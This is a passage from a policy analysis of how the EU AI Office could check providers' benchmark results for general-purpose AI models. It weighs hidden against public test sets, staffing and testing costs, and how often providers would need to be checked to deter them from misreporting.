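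The regulator could also use a hidden set to check the public one. If a model does much better or worse on the public questions than on similar hidden ones, the regulator has a reason to investigate. Small sets can only reveal large gaps, though. For a model at GPT-4o's level, each result on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the difference between two such sets has a standard error of about five. A gap would have to reach about ten points before the regulator could rule out chance. To detect a gap of five points, the regulator would need about 800 questions in each set. It would also have to compare the gap with those of other models, in case the hidden questions were harder.

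The best arrangement is probably a mixture of public and hidden tests. Providers would use the public tests to find out roughly where they stood, and the regulator would use the hidden ones for models near the threshold and for spot checks. At every six-month revision, the regulator could publish the hidden questions it was retiring, so that providers could examine the basis of past decisions. Until then, an independent expert could review disputed questions in confidence. The drawback is that someone has to constantly write new questions, check them and keep them secret.

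### Who runs the tests?

The Commission has the legal power to check a provider's results by demanding documents and running its own evaluations, and it can also request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

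The AI Office is shorter of staff than of legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. Uuk cites a *New York Times* report from late September that puts the Office's safety unit at about 40. The two figures may have been counted differently, so they don't necessarily show growth. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. The item predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints in the meantime.

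A team of 36 could handle running the benchmarks. By the JRC study's rules of thumb, each benchmark takes up to three working days and $1,000, so a basket of six would take at most 18 days and $6,000 per model. In August 2026, 41 models matched or exceeded GPT-5 on the ECI. Testing all of them would cost about $250,000 and take about 740 working days, or slightly more than a year's work for three people. Repeating the tests after each six-month revision would occupy nearly seven people. If the AI Office tested only the ten models nearest the threshold, one person could do it in less than a year.

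Maintaining the tests would take more work than running them. The AI Office's staff would have to find replacements for saturated benchmarks, write hidden questions, look for faulty ones, convert the threshold and answer providers' objections. They also have to follow up serious incidents and review providers' safety measures. Outside experts could do much of the technical work, as they did for the JRC study, but the AI Office would still need enough people to judge the quality of that work.

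Most testing would therefore have to remain with the providers, and the AI Office would check a sample. How large a sample it needs depends on the penalty. If misreporting saves a provider an amount C, and a check that uncovers it leads to a fine F, honest reporting is the cheaper choice when the probability of a check is above

C / F

If compliance costs €5 million, the invented figure used earlier, a small company facing the maximum fine of €15 million would need at least a one-in-three chance of being checked for the expected fine to match that cost. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a chance of one in 60 would be enough. These are minimums, since a check might miss the problem or the Commission might impose a smaller fine. The difference suggests that the AI Office should check small providers near the threshold more often than their size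 alone would justify.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. A benchmark threshold would make it more urgent to verify evaluation results, and compute claims would still need checking for as long as the compute threshold stayed in force.

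Martino Lena proposes a less demanding improvement. Providers make many decisions that affect a test result, including what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose that these were decisions. She suggests a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without prescribing them. For a benchmark threshold, a provider could submit a short record of the settings it tried, the runs it discarded and its reasons. A small team could read these records far faster than it could repeat the tests, and use them to decide which models to test itself.
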